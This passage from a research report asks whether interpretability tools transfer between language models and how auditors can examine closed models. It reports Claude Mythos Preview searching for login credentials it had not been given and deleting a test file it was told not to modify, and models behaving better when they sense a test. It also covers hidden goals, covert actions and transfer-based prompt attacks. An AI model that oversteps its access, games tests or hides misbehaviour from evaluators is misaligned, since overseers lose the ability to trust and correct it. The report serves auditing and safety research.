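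Researchers could test this by extracting a persona subspace from the original Olmo model and removing all of it while training one copy on medical advice and another on insecure code. If neither copy became misaligned, the two faults would share the subspace even though their directions differ. If the insecure-code copy still became misaligned, the two faults would probably have different causes. Researchers would also need to vary the data's format, since *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

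### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning provides another kind of evidence that models encode things in their own ways. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a teacher model that preferred owls could pass on that preference to a student model through lists of numbers, even after the researchers had filtered out any reference to owls. This worked mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model.

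Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that telling a model to love an animal acts much like adding a steering direction to its activations. The direction makes the model favor the animal and, as a side effect, slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student model with the same weights learns to imitate those numbers by learning nearly the same direction, so it acquires the preference too. In another model, the same pattern of numbers need not correspond to that direction. Steering a model with its own direction helped it predict number lists it had written under the same preference, but steering OLMo with its own directions made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

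Newer experiments show that transfer does not strictly require a shared base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on number lists and counted those that favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The last column shows those students' median increase in the probability of naming the animal.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
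|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 |

In Pythia, sharing starting weights helped transfer more than sharing the order of the data, but in OLMo, sharing a training corpus helped slightly more than sharing starting weights.

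The advantage of a shared model disappeared when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. These probabilities can include the animal's name, which means the same thing to both models. When the student learned from only the teacher's most likely tokens, excluding animal names left almost no transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, but some remained between copies of the same model. A trait can pass between unrelated models through the meaning of words, but transfer through data unrelated to the trait depends much more on shared weights.

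### Distillation between companies

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, and it can spread faults as well as skills. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, passed misalignment to students through harmless prompts, even when the teacher only scored text that the student had written. Each student and its teacher started from the same model, so this does not show whether misalignment would also spread between models from different developers.

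In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters and then had it answer unrelated instructions. Another copy of the Qwen model got better at counting letters after training on these answers. A Nemotron model trained on the same answers scored 9.5% on letter counting, against 9.3% for a control model.

None of these studies measured whether distillation makes two developers' models more similar internally. The letter-counting result concerns a skill that the answers did not demonstrate, and a student might still come to represent what the answers do express as its teacher does. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of one base model, one on a rival model's outputs and the other on the same amount of text from elsewhere. They would then check whether the first copy's activations were more similar to the rival's than the second copy's were,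 and whether the rival's probes and directions worked better in the first copy than in the second.

Until someone has done this, the student's starting weights are a better guide to transfer than its teacher. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes work by Tsatsos, who applied probes from four base models to distilled models descended from them. Tsatsos judged the probes reusable because they still ranked prompts well enough, but they wrongly flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

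### Different sizes in one family

With a good map, it may matter little whether two models of different sizes come from the same family. Armstrong and colleagues' refusal directions transferred well even between families once the maps included task prompts. Number preferences transferred about as weakly between two sizes of Pythia as between Pythia and OLMo.

Knowing that two models share a family is more useful for deciding where to look, as with the number-comparison heads in the Qwen models. But steering caused refusals at different depths in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B.

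### After a version update

Shire and Kim tested what happens when a developer replaces a model and the probe stays the same. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and applied both unchanged to the next public release. Four of their comparisons were between successive chat models:

| Update | Change in false alarms | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
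|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | × 2.25 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B | × 1.03 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | × 1.17 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |

After the Mistral update, the probe caught half as many harmful prompts, but its AUROC hardly changed. If an update lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking that AUROC measures stays the same, but fewer harmful prompts reach the old threshold. The full set of 18 comparisons also included steps from base to chat models. The false-alarm rate changed by at least a factor of two in 11 of the 18, while AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of them.

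AUROC fell much less here than in Duan's experiments. Shire and Kim used the best layer for each probe and averaged the activations over many tokens, while Duan tested six fixed layers and read only the last token. Shire and Kim also trained their probes on more data. These differences may affect AUROC as much as the update does.

After an update that continues from the old weights, an auditor can reasonably start with the old probe and expect it to rank prompts well. The auditor still needs to reset the threshold on harmless prompts, which restored the intended false-alarm rate in all nine cases where Shire and Kim report it. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones does not remove the need for this step. A ridge regression map preserved the ranking, but the false-alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. The auditor also needs labeled harmful prompts to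 measure how many the probe catches.

The same auditor can reuse the base model's SAE to look for known features, but can't use it to conclude that the update added no new ones. An old steering direction needs a new test against random directions, because the Olmo result shows that steering with an old direction can make a closely related model worse.

Successive versions of a model may not share weights. Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because the width of the residual stream had changed, so a probe trained on Gemma 2 could not run on Gemma 3. An auditor in that position has to treat the new release like a model from another family, and either fit a map between the two models or build new tools.

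## What can findings from open models tell an auditor about a closed one?

Anyone can record the activations of two open models and fit a map between them. With a closed model, the auditor can do only what the developer permits, and outside auditors have mostly had to work from the model's answers.

### What each level of access allows

In 2024, Casper and colleagues described "de facto white-box" access, a middle ground between seeing only a model's answers and holding its weights. An auditor with this access can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. The researchers considered this enough for mechanistic interpretability.

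*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, and the three levels are an attempt to do so. The last column of the table below adds what an auditor could reuse from an open model.

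| Access level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Answers, written reasoning, and versions without safety training | Hypotheses, test prompts, and an open model that reads the answers |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also the probabilities of output tokens, and fine-tuning on the auditor's own data | The same, with more precise measurements of behavior |
| AL3 (white-box), reading | Also activations and gradients | Likely layers, maps and probes |
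| AL3 (white-box), changing | Also the ability to alter activations | Steering directions, and explanations to test by intervention |

Charnock and colleagues treat reading and changing activations as one level of access. The table separates them because a probe only requires reading activations, while steering requires changing them. Partial access could also be useful. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) say in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that information about individual layers is enough for SAEs and steering directions, but that tracing circuits takes more comprehensive access.

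### Working from answers alone

Without a closed model's activations, an auditor can't fit a map between them and an open model's, so probes and directions from the open model can't be applied to the closed one. The auditor can still turn a finding into a test of behavior. For example, GPT-OSS-20B has a copyright-refusal feature, so an auditor could ask a closed model for recipes, proverbs and other harmless text, and count needless refusals. If the model answered everything, the auditor would learn little about its internals, because GPT-OSS-20B itself refused a recipe only after researchers strengthened the feature.

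White-box access to an open model can also help an auditor write better test prompts for a closed one. In a transfer-based attack, which Casper and colleagues list among the techniques that need only black-box access, an attacker develops a prompt on one model and then tries it on another. Gradients from the first model show which changes to the wording bring it closer to misbehaving. If the closed model misbehaves when given the prompt, the auditor has direct evidence of a problem that doesn't depend on the open model. If it doesn't, the prompt may simply have exploited a quirk of the open model.

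Black-box methods can beat white-box ones even when both are available. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts results from AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, where black-box tools outperformed white-box tools. Some tools that worked in isolation also failed when an AI investigator used them. In another study, where models were trained to keep a secret, writing the start of the model's reply for it was better at revealing the secret than any white-box method. The paper's explanation is that white-box access adds little when the text already contains the answer.

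### Open models as readers

An auditor can also give a closed model's answers to an open model and apply a probe to the open model's activations. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) did this in *Grounding Probes* with answers based on supplied documents. The open model reads the documents, the question and the answer, but generates no text. They average its middle-layer activations over the answer's tokens, and a probe uses that average to predict whether the answer contains anything the documents don't support.

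The probe for unsupported answers was trained on 15,090 answers labeled by people and tested on 2,700 others. The answers came from six models released in 2023, two of them closed, including GPT-4. The AUROC was 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter reader and 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Asking the same kinds of reader directly whether an answer was unsupported gave an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728. Leaving one of the six models out of the training data lowered the probe's AUROC by about 0.02, so such a probe can be useful for a model whose answers were not in its training data.

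In other experiments, too, the choice of reader mattered little. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, compared seven readers, the largest 18 times the size of the smallest, and their scores differed by only 2.3 percentage points. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), a probe's score on other models' answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's answers.

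Reader probes do less well when errors are rare. Rathmayr and colleagues also report F1, which is high only if a detector catches most errors and raises few false alarms. F1 was 0.74 to 0.76 overall but about 0.40 for the two models that made unsupported claims in roughly 10% of their answers. GPT-4, at 9.3%, appears to be one of the two. With fewer errors to find, false alarms make up a larger share of what the probe flags. An auditor would probably face this problem with any accurate model and would have to set a new threshold for that model.

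A reader probe can also respond to something other than factual support. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) used Gemma-2-9B as a reader and found that its probe worked almost as well on news datasets it had not been trained on. But when the researchers ran the probe on a million passages of unrelated text, its most negative scores were associated with repeated content.

However good the reader is, it receives only text, so if two models write the same words in the same conversation, it computes the same activations and gives both the same score. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) created a case where this matters by comparing two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, although one had it. They removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. A probe on the models' own activations separated the lies from the honest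 denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a false-alarm rate of 3%.

A reader model's activations are evidence about the text and the reader, and measuring them can't show what the closed model computed. A reader model is therefore suitable for checking an answer against documents, but it can't establish whether a closed model is lying about its own goals.

### Is an open model from the same company a better stand-in?

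The study that checked Anthropic's claims about Claude 3 Sonnet used Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different company. Auditors of OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini models could use a more closely related open model, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS or Google's Gemma. Models from the same company may share training data, a tokenizer and rules about what to refuse. That is a good reason to start testing a closed GPT model with prompts developed on GPT-OSS, but a weaker reason to expect the two models to have the same internals.

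Among open models, sharing a developer helped predict where the number-comparison heads are, but not where steering causes refusals. Armstrong and colleagues' refusal directions worked across families. An open release may also differ more from the same company's closed flagship than two sizes of Qwen differ from each other.

Armstrong and colleagues used only open models, so their results can't show whether GPT-OSS is a better source for OpenAI's closed GPT models than Qwen or Llama. OpenAI could test this by fitting maps from all three to one of its closed models, then publish the recovery for each. Google could do the same with Gemma and Gemini. If a company's own open model did no better than the others, auditors would do best to start from whichever open model researchers have studied most.

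At AL2, an outside auditor might be able to use fine-tuning to get indirect evidence of whether two models share weights. Subliminal learning through number lists is strongest between models that share weights, so the auditor could train a closed model on lists from a GPT-OSS teacher and check whether it picks up the teacher's preference. A strong effect would suggest a shared origin, but a weak one would not rule it out. Even if the models do share an origin, a particular probe may not work.

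Size is another source of uncertainty. The largest model in Armstrong and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B, has 72 billion parameters. Developers often keep the size of their closed models secret, and *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes even a model's size as potentially very sensitive. Researchers could reduce this uncertainty without any developer's help by testing larger open models. Some are now much larger than Qwen2.5-72B, such as GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters.

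If a developer keeps a model's architecture secret, an auditor can't convert a relative depth of 0.6 into a layer number without knowing how many layers the model has. The auditor also can't tell whether an explanation in terms of attention heads applies, since the model may use a different kind of attention. The developer could still give the auditor activations labeled by relative depth without disclosing the design.

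### Reading a closed model's activations

Once the developer provides activations, the auditor can fit a map from an open model to the closed one and use it to transfer probes. But the same access often lets the auditor build a tool directly on the closed model. For refusal, an auditor who followed Armstrong and colleagues would need to run the closed model on 5,400 prompts to fit their general map, but only 256 to find a refusal direction in the closed model itself.

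Carrying a tool over from an open model makes more sense when the auditor can label examples only in the open model. Researchers can train an open model to have a hidden goal, so they know which of its denials are lies. They don't know this about a closed model whose goals they are auditing. A probe carried over from the open model might help, but the evidence for transfer is weakest in this case, as Syed's results on misalignment directions showed.

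Anthropic has examined its own closed models mainly with native tools. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one that turns activations into readable text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, turns an activation h into a written description z. The second turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training minimizes

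‖h − ĥ‖²

so the description has to preserve information about h. The descriptions were good enough to recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

An NLA's descriptions can include false details, such as naming a particular king when the passage is about a royal dynasty and never mentions him. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighboring tokens, and check them with other methods. In an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers.

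They also gave NLAs to AI agents investigating the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit its graders. The agents could find the cause of the misbehavior without the training data, which an outside auditor may not get.

An auditor who has only the closed model's activations can't build an NLA this way, because that requires copies of the model itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained NLAs for several open models, so the auditor could try mapping the closed model's activations into the activation space of one of those models and reading its NLA's descriptions. This would need careful testing, since an NLA might produce a fluent description of an activation that the mapping had garbled.

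### What internal access revealed about Claude Mythos Preview

An audit based only on a model's answers can miss that the model suspects a test, and a model with that suspicion may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic looked for such suspicions in Claude Mythos Preview by applying an activation verbalizer just before the model's replies in simulated conversations, after removing conversations that mentioned testing. According to the model's system card (2026), 83.0% of its turns showed no awareness of being tested, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness.

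Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that awareness was only internal in 6.5% of turns and only in the model's words in 0.8%, which leaves 0.3% with both. An auditor who read everything the model wrote, including its reasoning, would have missed about six in seven of the turns in which Anthropic counted the model as aware.

The exact percentage is uncertain because nobody can check the verbalizer against what the model represented. Anthropic also built a probe for awareness of testing, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Results from real use are more reassuring, since only seven of about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's internal use of the model for coding showed signs of unspoken awareness. But the simulated conversations involved higher stakes than ordinary coding, so the verbalizer might produce more false alarms in real high-stakes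 situations.

Finding out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior requires steering, so Anthropic then took an early version of the model and subtracted directions for recognizing a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behavior increased moderately, mostly as cooperation with misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Random directions had smaller or insignificant effects, so general disruption does not explain the whole increase.

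Steering also showed that a feature's description may not predict its effect. During one task, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. When Anthropic strengthened this feature, the model searched less and often refused outright. An auditor who had found a similar feature in an open model and assumed that it promotes risky behavior could have predicted the opposite.

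In another case, the model deleted a test file that it had been told not to modify. On about 10% of the transcript's tokens, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned how a grader might react. Anthropic's SAE had no active feature for awareness of a grader, which Anthropic suspects is because the SAE was too small to have learned one. If an SAE trained on the model itself can miss such awareness, an auditor has even less reason to rule it out when an SAE borrowed from an open model has no active feature for it.

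Anthropic also reused some tools in these investigations. It made the verbalizer from an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview and trained the SAE on one snapshot from late in training. A developer can move tools between successive versions of its closed model this way with far less uncertainty than an outsider who starts from Llama.

Some causal tests don't require access to a model's activations. For example, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The standard interface doesn't allow this kind of editing, but allowing it would expose much less of a model than releasing its activations.

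### The access auditors have and the access they want

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access to closed models. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute also had little time to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each had less than a week, although under the EU code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

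In May 2026, Apollo Research called for outside evaluators to receive activations and to have the same access as a company's internal evaluators. If a developer uses steering to reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested, Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to use the same steering. They would then not need to transfer a steering direction from an open model. However, they would have to trust the developer's direction, so a transferred one could still be useful as an independent check.

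Brundage and colleagues approach access from a different angle, by asking how much confidence an audit should provide. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1:** an audit lasting a few weeks that relies heavily on what the company says.
- **AAL-2:** a review over several months in which auditors gather most of the evidence themselves.
- **AAL-3:** white-box access, continuous monitoring and comprehensive interpretability research.
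- **AAL-4:** enough verification to catch deliberate deception by the company, including small hidden training runs.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. Auditors at the lower levels may sometimes get activations, but can't count on getting them. For now, many auditors will be able to reuse only hypotheses, test prompts and reader models.

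### Security objections and secure enclaves

Developers have reasons to withhold internal access. Charnock and colleagues explain that activations and gradients can help someone reverse-engineer a model and, in some cases, recover parts of its weights. Even output probabilities can reveal the width of the residual stream. Evaluators who work for several companies could also pass on what they learn, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can keep the weights on their own servers, log what evaluators do, and bind them by contract, as other industries do.

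In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a project that Google supported, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts, some from AI developers, and rated the risks of each kind of access. They rated the risk of model theft as high when evaluators can read a model's internals, and judged the ability to change those internals the riskiest kind of access overall.

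These ratings are a weaker argument against interpretability than they first appear, because they group together different kinds of access. The category for reading internals includes both activations and weights. Copying the weights gives someone the whole model, which is much more than they would get by recording one layer's activations on a few thousand prompts. The category for changing internals combines steering, which ends when the run ends, with fine-tuning and the removal of safety controls. Separate ratings for activations and steering would help developers decide what they could safely offer. Hurel and colleagues propose safeguards such as session logs, systems that prevent data from leaving, and secure enclaves, and do not recommend a blanket ban.

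A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the computer's operator and can prove cryptographically which program it ran. The developer supplies the weights, the auditor supplies the tests, and the enclave releases only results that both have agreed on. This protects the auditor too, because the developer can't train a model to pass tests it hasn't seen.

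McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a design by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, that lets auditors record activations and steer a model inside an enclave. They work with Tinfoil, which provided the enclave platform, so they have a commercial interest in its success. In a trial on GLM-5.1, interpretability tools ran 33% to 38% slower inside an enclave than outside one.

The interpretability tools cause a larger delay. In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the interpretability tool, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave. The last is almost five times the normal duration, which would be a burden for continuous monitoring but tolerable for an audit of a few thousand prompts. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect to recover some of the speed by slowing only the layers under study.

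The trial shows that the technique can handle a very large model, but GLM-5.1 is open, so the trial doesn't show that a developer will accept the technique for a closed model. Brundage and colleagues mention an enclave test involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it covered only small systems that were not in production. They also propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, which established auditing standards already provide for.

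An enclave would work well for reusing findings from open models. The auditor could bring in an open model's activations and directions as ordinary files, fit the map inside, and leave with only the recovery and the results for random directions. The map would have to stay in the enclave because its number of columns would reveal the width of the closed model's residual stream.

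## How much money and work would transfer save?

Transferring a tool from one model to another saves an auditor money only if it replaces something expensive. An internal audit has six main costs, and transfer reduces some much more than others.

| Cost | What the auditor pays for | Does transfer reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Agreements with the developer, security, supervised sessions | No, because fitting a map also requires the target's activations |
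| Computing | Running models on prompts and storing activations | Rarely, because a map requires running two models |
| Labeled examples | People who decide which answers are true, harmful or deceptive | Sometimes, by a few dozen labels in the best-measured case |
| Training dictionaries | Fitting SAEs or crosscoders | Partly, by 30–50% between two small related models |
| Interpretation | Describing features and deciding which ones matter | Partly, if the descriptions still fit |
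| Validation | Testing whether a tool works in this model | No, because a carried tool needs at least as much testing |

### What a dictionary costs

Researchers measure computing in GPU-hours, meaning hours on one of the chips that run AI models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports about 12 hours on an Nvidia H100 to train one SAE on 1.5 billion tokens. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports much higher figures for single layers of two small models: 116 hours on the older A100 chip for Qwen3-1.7B, and 352 hours for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the same training text. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, these SAEs cost from about $36 to about $1,100 each.

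Covering a whole model takes far more computing. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that training the Gemma Scope SAEs took about 15% as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B itself, and that the saved activations filled about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes). *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Anyone can download its dictionaries, so an auditor of Gemma 3 can avoid most of the training cost without transferring anything between models. Transfer could save the most on a large model that has no public dictionaries.

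Training is also only part of the computing. For a crosscoder on models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* lists 8 H100-hours per model to collect activations, 10 A100-hours to train, and 6 H100-hours to find the text that activates each feature most strongly. Llama 3.1 8B required two and a half to three times as many GPU-hours.

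Failed attempts add to the cost. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* estimates that the whole project used two to three times as much computing as the listed experiments. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a study of dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input, reports 1,000 to 1,200 hours on H200 chips, excluding exploratory runs. An auditor who starts from settings that worked on another model may avoid some failed runs. That saving comes from reusing a method and doesn't require a map.

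### Describing the features

Language models have made it cheap to describe features. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

More careful descriptions cost more, but still not much. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents an AI agent that proposes a description, tests it on new text and revises it over four rounds. This cost $0.006 per feature with a small model, 34 times as much as a single untested description. It would cost up to $0.13 per feature with the most expensive models. At those rates, describing all 131,072 features in Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder would cost about $800 to $17,000.

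Reusing descriptions from another model would save only part of this cost, because the auditor would still have to check that they fit. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), interpreting 540 features cost about $50: $5 for writing the descriptions and $45 for scoring them. An auditor who reused all 540 descriptions and scored them again would save $5.

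A better way to save money may be to describe fewer features. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts protein structures, tested a filter that keeps only features that reappear in independently trained dictionaries. The filter reduced the cost of finding one interpretable feature from $1.69 to $0.33, although it found fewer of them. Judging a full dictionary of 2,048 features would cost about $43 with the filter and $420 without it. But the filter requires training extra dictionaries, and at the prices above, even one could cost more than the $377 saved.

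People still have to decide which descriptions are worrying and design tests for them. At an assumed $100 an hour, a week of a specialist's work costs $4,000, more than training any of the single SAEs above. Transfer could therefore save more by giving the specialist a short list of features to investigate than by reducing the computing bill.

### How many labels does a carried tool replace?

Armstrong and colleagues measured how many labels transfer saves by also building each tool directly in the target model, using the same prompts they used to transfer it. The table shows average recovery in four of their five runs. For correctness, 100% recovery means matching the effect of a direction built in the target from 50 labeled questions.

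| Tool | Prompts run on the target | Carried, without target labels | Built in the target, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 harmful and 16 harmless | 103% | 97% |
| Correctness on ARC | 10 questions | 44% | 70% |
| Correctness on ARC | 25 questions | 65% | 86% |
| Correctness on ARC | 200 questions | 88% | 109% |
| Correctness on TruthfulQA | 10 questions | 91% | 96% |
| Correctness on TruthfulQA | 200 questions | 98% | 101% |

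Transferring the refusal direction from one model to another saves no labeling work. To build a new one, an auditor only needs to know which prompts are harmful, and the auditor already knows that from choosing them. The successful transfer is evidence that the models handle refusal in similar ways, but it doesn't make an audit cheaper.

The carried ARC direction saved some labeling. With 200 unlabeled questions, it recovered 88%, about as much as a direction built from 25 labeled questions in the target. On TruthfulQA, a direction built from 25 labeled questions did slightly better than the carried one (99% against 98%). A sentiment probe carried with 10 unlabeled reviews was 9 percentage points more accurate than one built from 10 labeled reviews, but with 25 reviews the labeled probe was slightly better.

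The saving may be even smaller than 25 labels, because labels usually depend on the text rather than the model. The right answer to an ARC question, for example, is the same for Llama and Gemma. An auditor who has the 50 labeled questions used on the source model can run them through the target model and build a native direction without labeling anything new.

Transferring a tool saves labels when the auditor can't reuse the source model's examples, either because they are private or because, as with lies about a hidden goal, the labels describe that model's own behavior. At $100 an hour, 25 labels would cost $2,500 if an expert needed an hour to judge each example, but only about $40 if anyone could judge one in a minute. Deception is probably closer to the expert case, but Armstrong and colleagues did not test a deception probe, so the figure of 25 labels may not apply to it.

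### Starting one dictionary from another

Chen and colleagues measured how much training they could save by reusing an SAE from a smaller model. They could use their pair of maps to convert an activation from the large model, run the small model's SAE on it, and convert the result back. Because both maps are linear apart from a constant shift, Chen and colleagues could merge the maps into the SAE's weights to get an ordinary SAE for the large model.

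This SAE's directions all lie in a space with only as many dimensions as the small model's stream, so it misses part of what the large model represents. Chen and colleagues therefore used it as a starting point and kept training. Going from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, they explained around 90% of the variance with 30% to 50% fewer arithmetic operations than they needed when starting from random weights. This comparison includes the operations used to fit the maps. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more operations than it saved.

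The comparison leaves out the cost of collecting activations, which the auditor pays either way. If collecting them costs as much as training from scratch, the total saving falls to 15–25%. For a 12-hour SAE, a 30–50% saving is worth only $11 to $18 at the assumed price. The same percentage saved on a suite like Gemma Scope would be worth much more, but Chen and colleagues measured the saving only in small models from the same family.

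### Costs that transfer adds

Fitting a map for probes and directions takes little compute. Armstrong and colleagues ran all their experiments on two workstation GPUs, although they had to store the two largest models in compressed form.

Comparing whole dictionaries across families takes more work. For one crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken collected 100 million pairs of activations, which meant running both models and matching up their different tokenizers. This is less text than the 1.5 billion tokens used for the 12-hour SAE, but an auditor would have to repeat the work for each new pair of models unless they used a dictionary shared by several models.

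The auditor also has to pay to check the results. To compare their crosscoder with a standard one, Jiralerspong and Bricken sampled 500 Llama-exclusive features, 500 Qwen-exclusive features and 500 shared features from each. They ran their exclusivity test on the features that were interpretable and had a clear steering effect, and checked 25 of the AI judge's ratings by hand.

Standard tests of an SAE take much less compute than this. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports 500 to 650 H100-hours for evaluation, several times the compute used for training, but that total covers six tests on each of 244 training snapshots. Testing one snapshot took 2 to 3 hours, about a fifth of the training time for an SAE that trains in 12 hours. These tests measure general quality, so an auditor would still need to test the specific behavior under investigation.

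### When is transfer worth trying?

Let N be the cost of building and checking a native tool, T the cost of carrying and checking one from another model, and q the probability that the carried tool works. If it fails, the auditor still has to build the native tool, so

expected cost with transfer = T + (1 − q)N

This is less than N when

q > T/N

Suppose, using invented numbers, that doing the work from scratch costs N = 100, trying transfer costs T = 30, and transfer succeeds with probability q = 0.6. The expected cost of trying transfer first is 30 + 0.4 × 100 = 70, which saves 30. At these costs, transfer would be worth trying if its probability of success were above 30%.

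The result changes if several tools can share a map. Suppose the map costs 60, and carrying and checking each tool costs another 10. For a single tool, T is 70 and the expected cost is 110, which is worse than starting from scratch. For five tools, T falls to 60/5 + 10 = 22 per tool, and the expected cost per tool falls to 62. The tools would have to work at the same layer, and the map's prompts would have to cover them all.

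For refusal, T is larger than N because fitting the map takes many more prompts than building a native direction, so transferring the direction can't save money even if it always works. For correctness, N depends mainly on the price of a label.

The check also has to be cheaper than building a native tool. Calculating recovery requires the native tool, so an auditor who does it has already spent N. To save money, the auditor has to rely on other tests, such as measuring the carried tool's effect on behavior and comparing it with the effect of random directions.

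The probability q is the hardest number to estimate. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts added to the map, 97% of Armstrong and colleagues' refusal runs recovered at least 80% of the native effect. In Syed's experiment, none of the 12 transferred misalignment directions worked clearly better than random ones. An auditor looking for a new kind of misalignment has little basis for choosing a value of q between these extremes.

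The rule also assumes that the auditor notices every failure. If a transferred tool fails and the auditor doesn't notice, they never build the native one, and the apparent saving comes from leaving the model unexamined.

### Reusing evidence under the EU code of practice

Developers could save more if regulators accepted evidence about one model when assessing another. The EU's code of practice allows this to a limited extent. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code.

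The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does not require developers to repeat parts of a model's earlier risk assessments that are still appropriate. It also reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out the conditions, which a developer must meet separately for each risk.

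For the reference model:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has passed a full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for other models if the developer has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights.
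- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

For the new model:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on light tests of general abilities and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
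- The developer knows of no difference that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

The developer must allow a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. In return, it can skip independent external evaluations for that risk and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release. It must still run its own evaluations of the model. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

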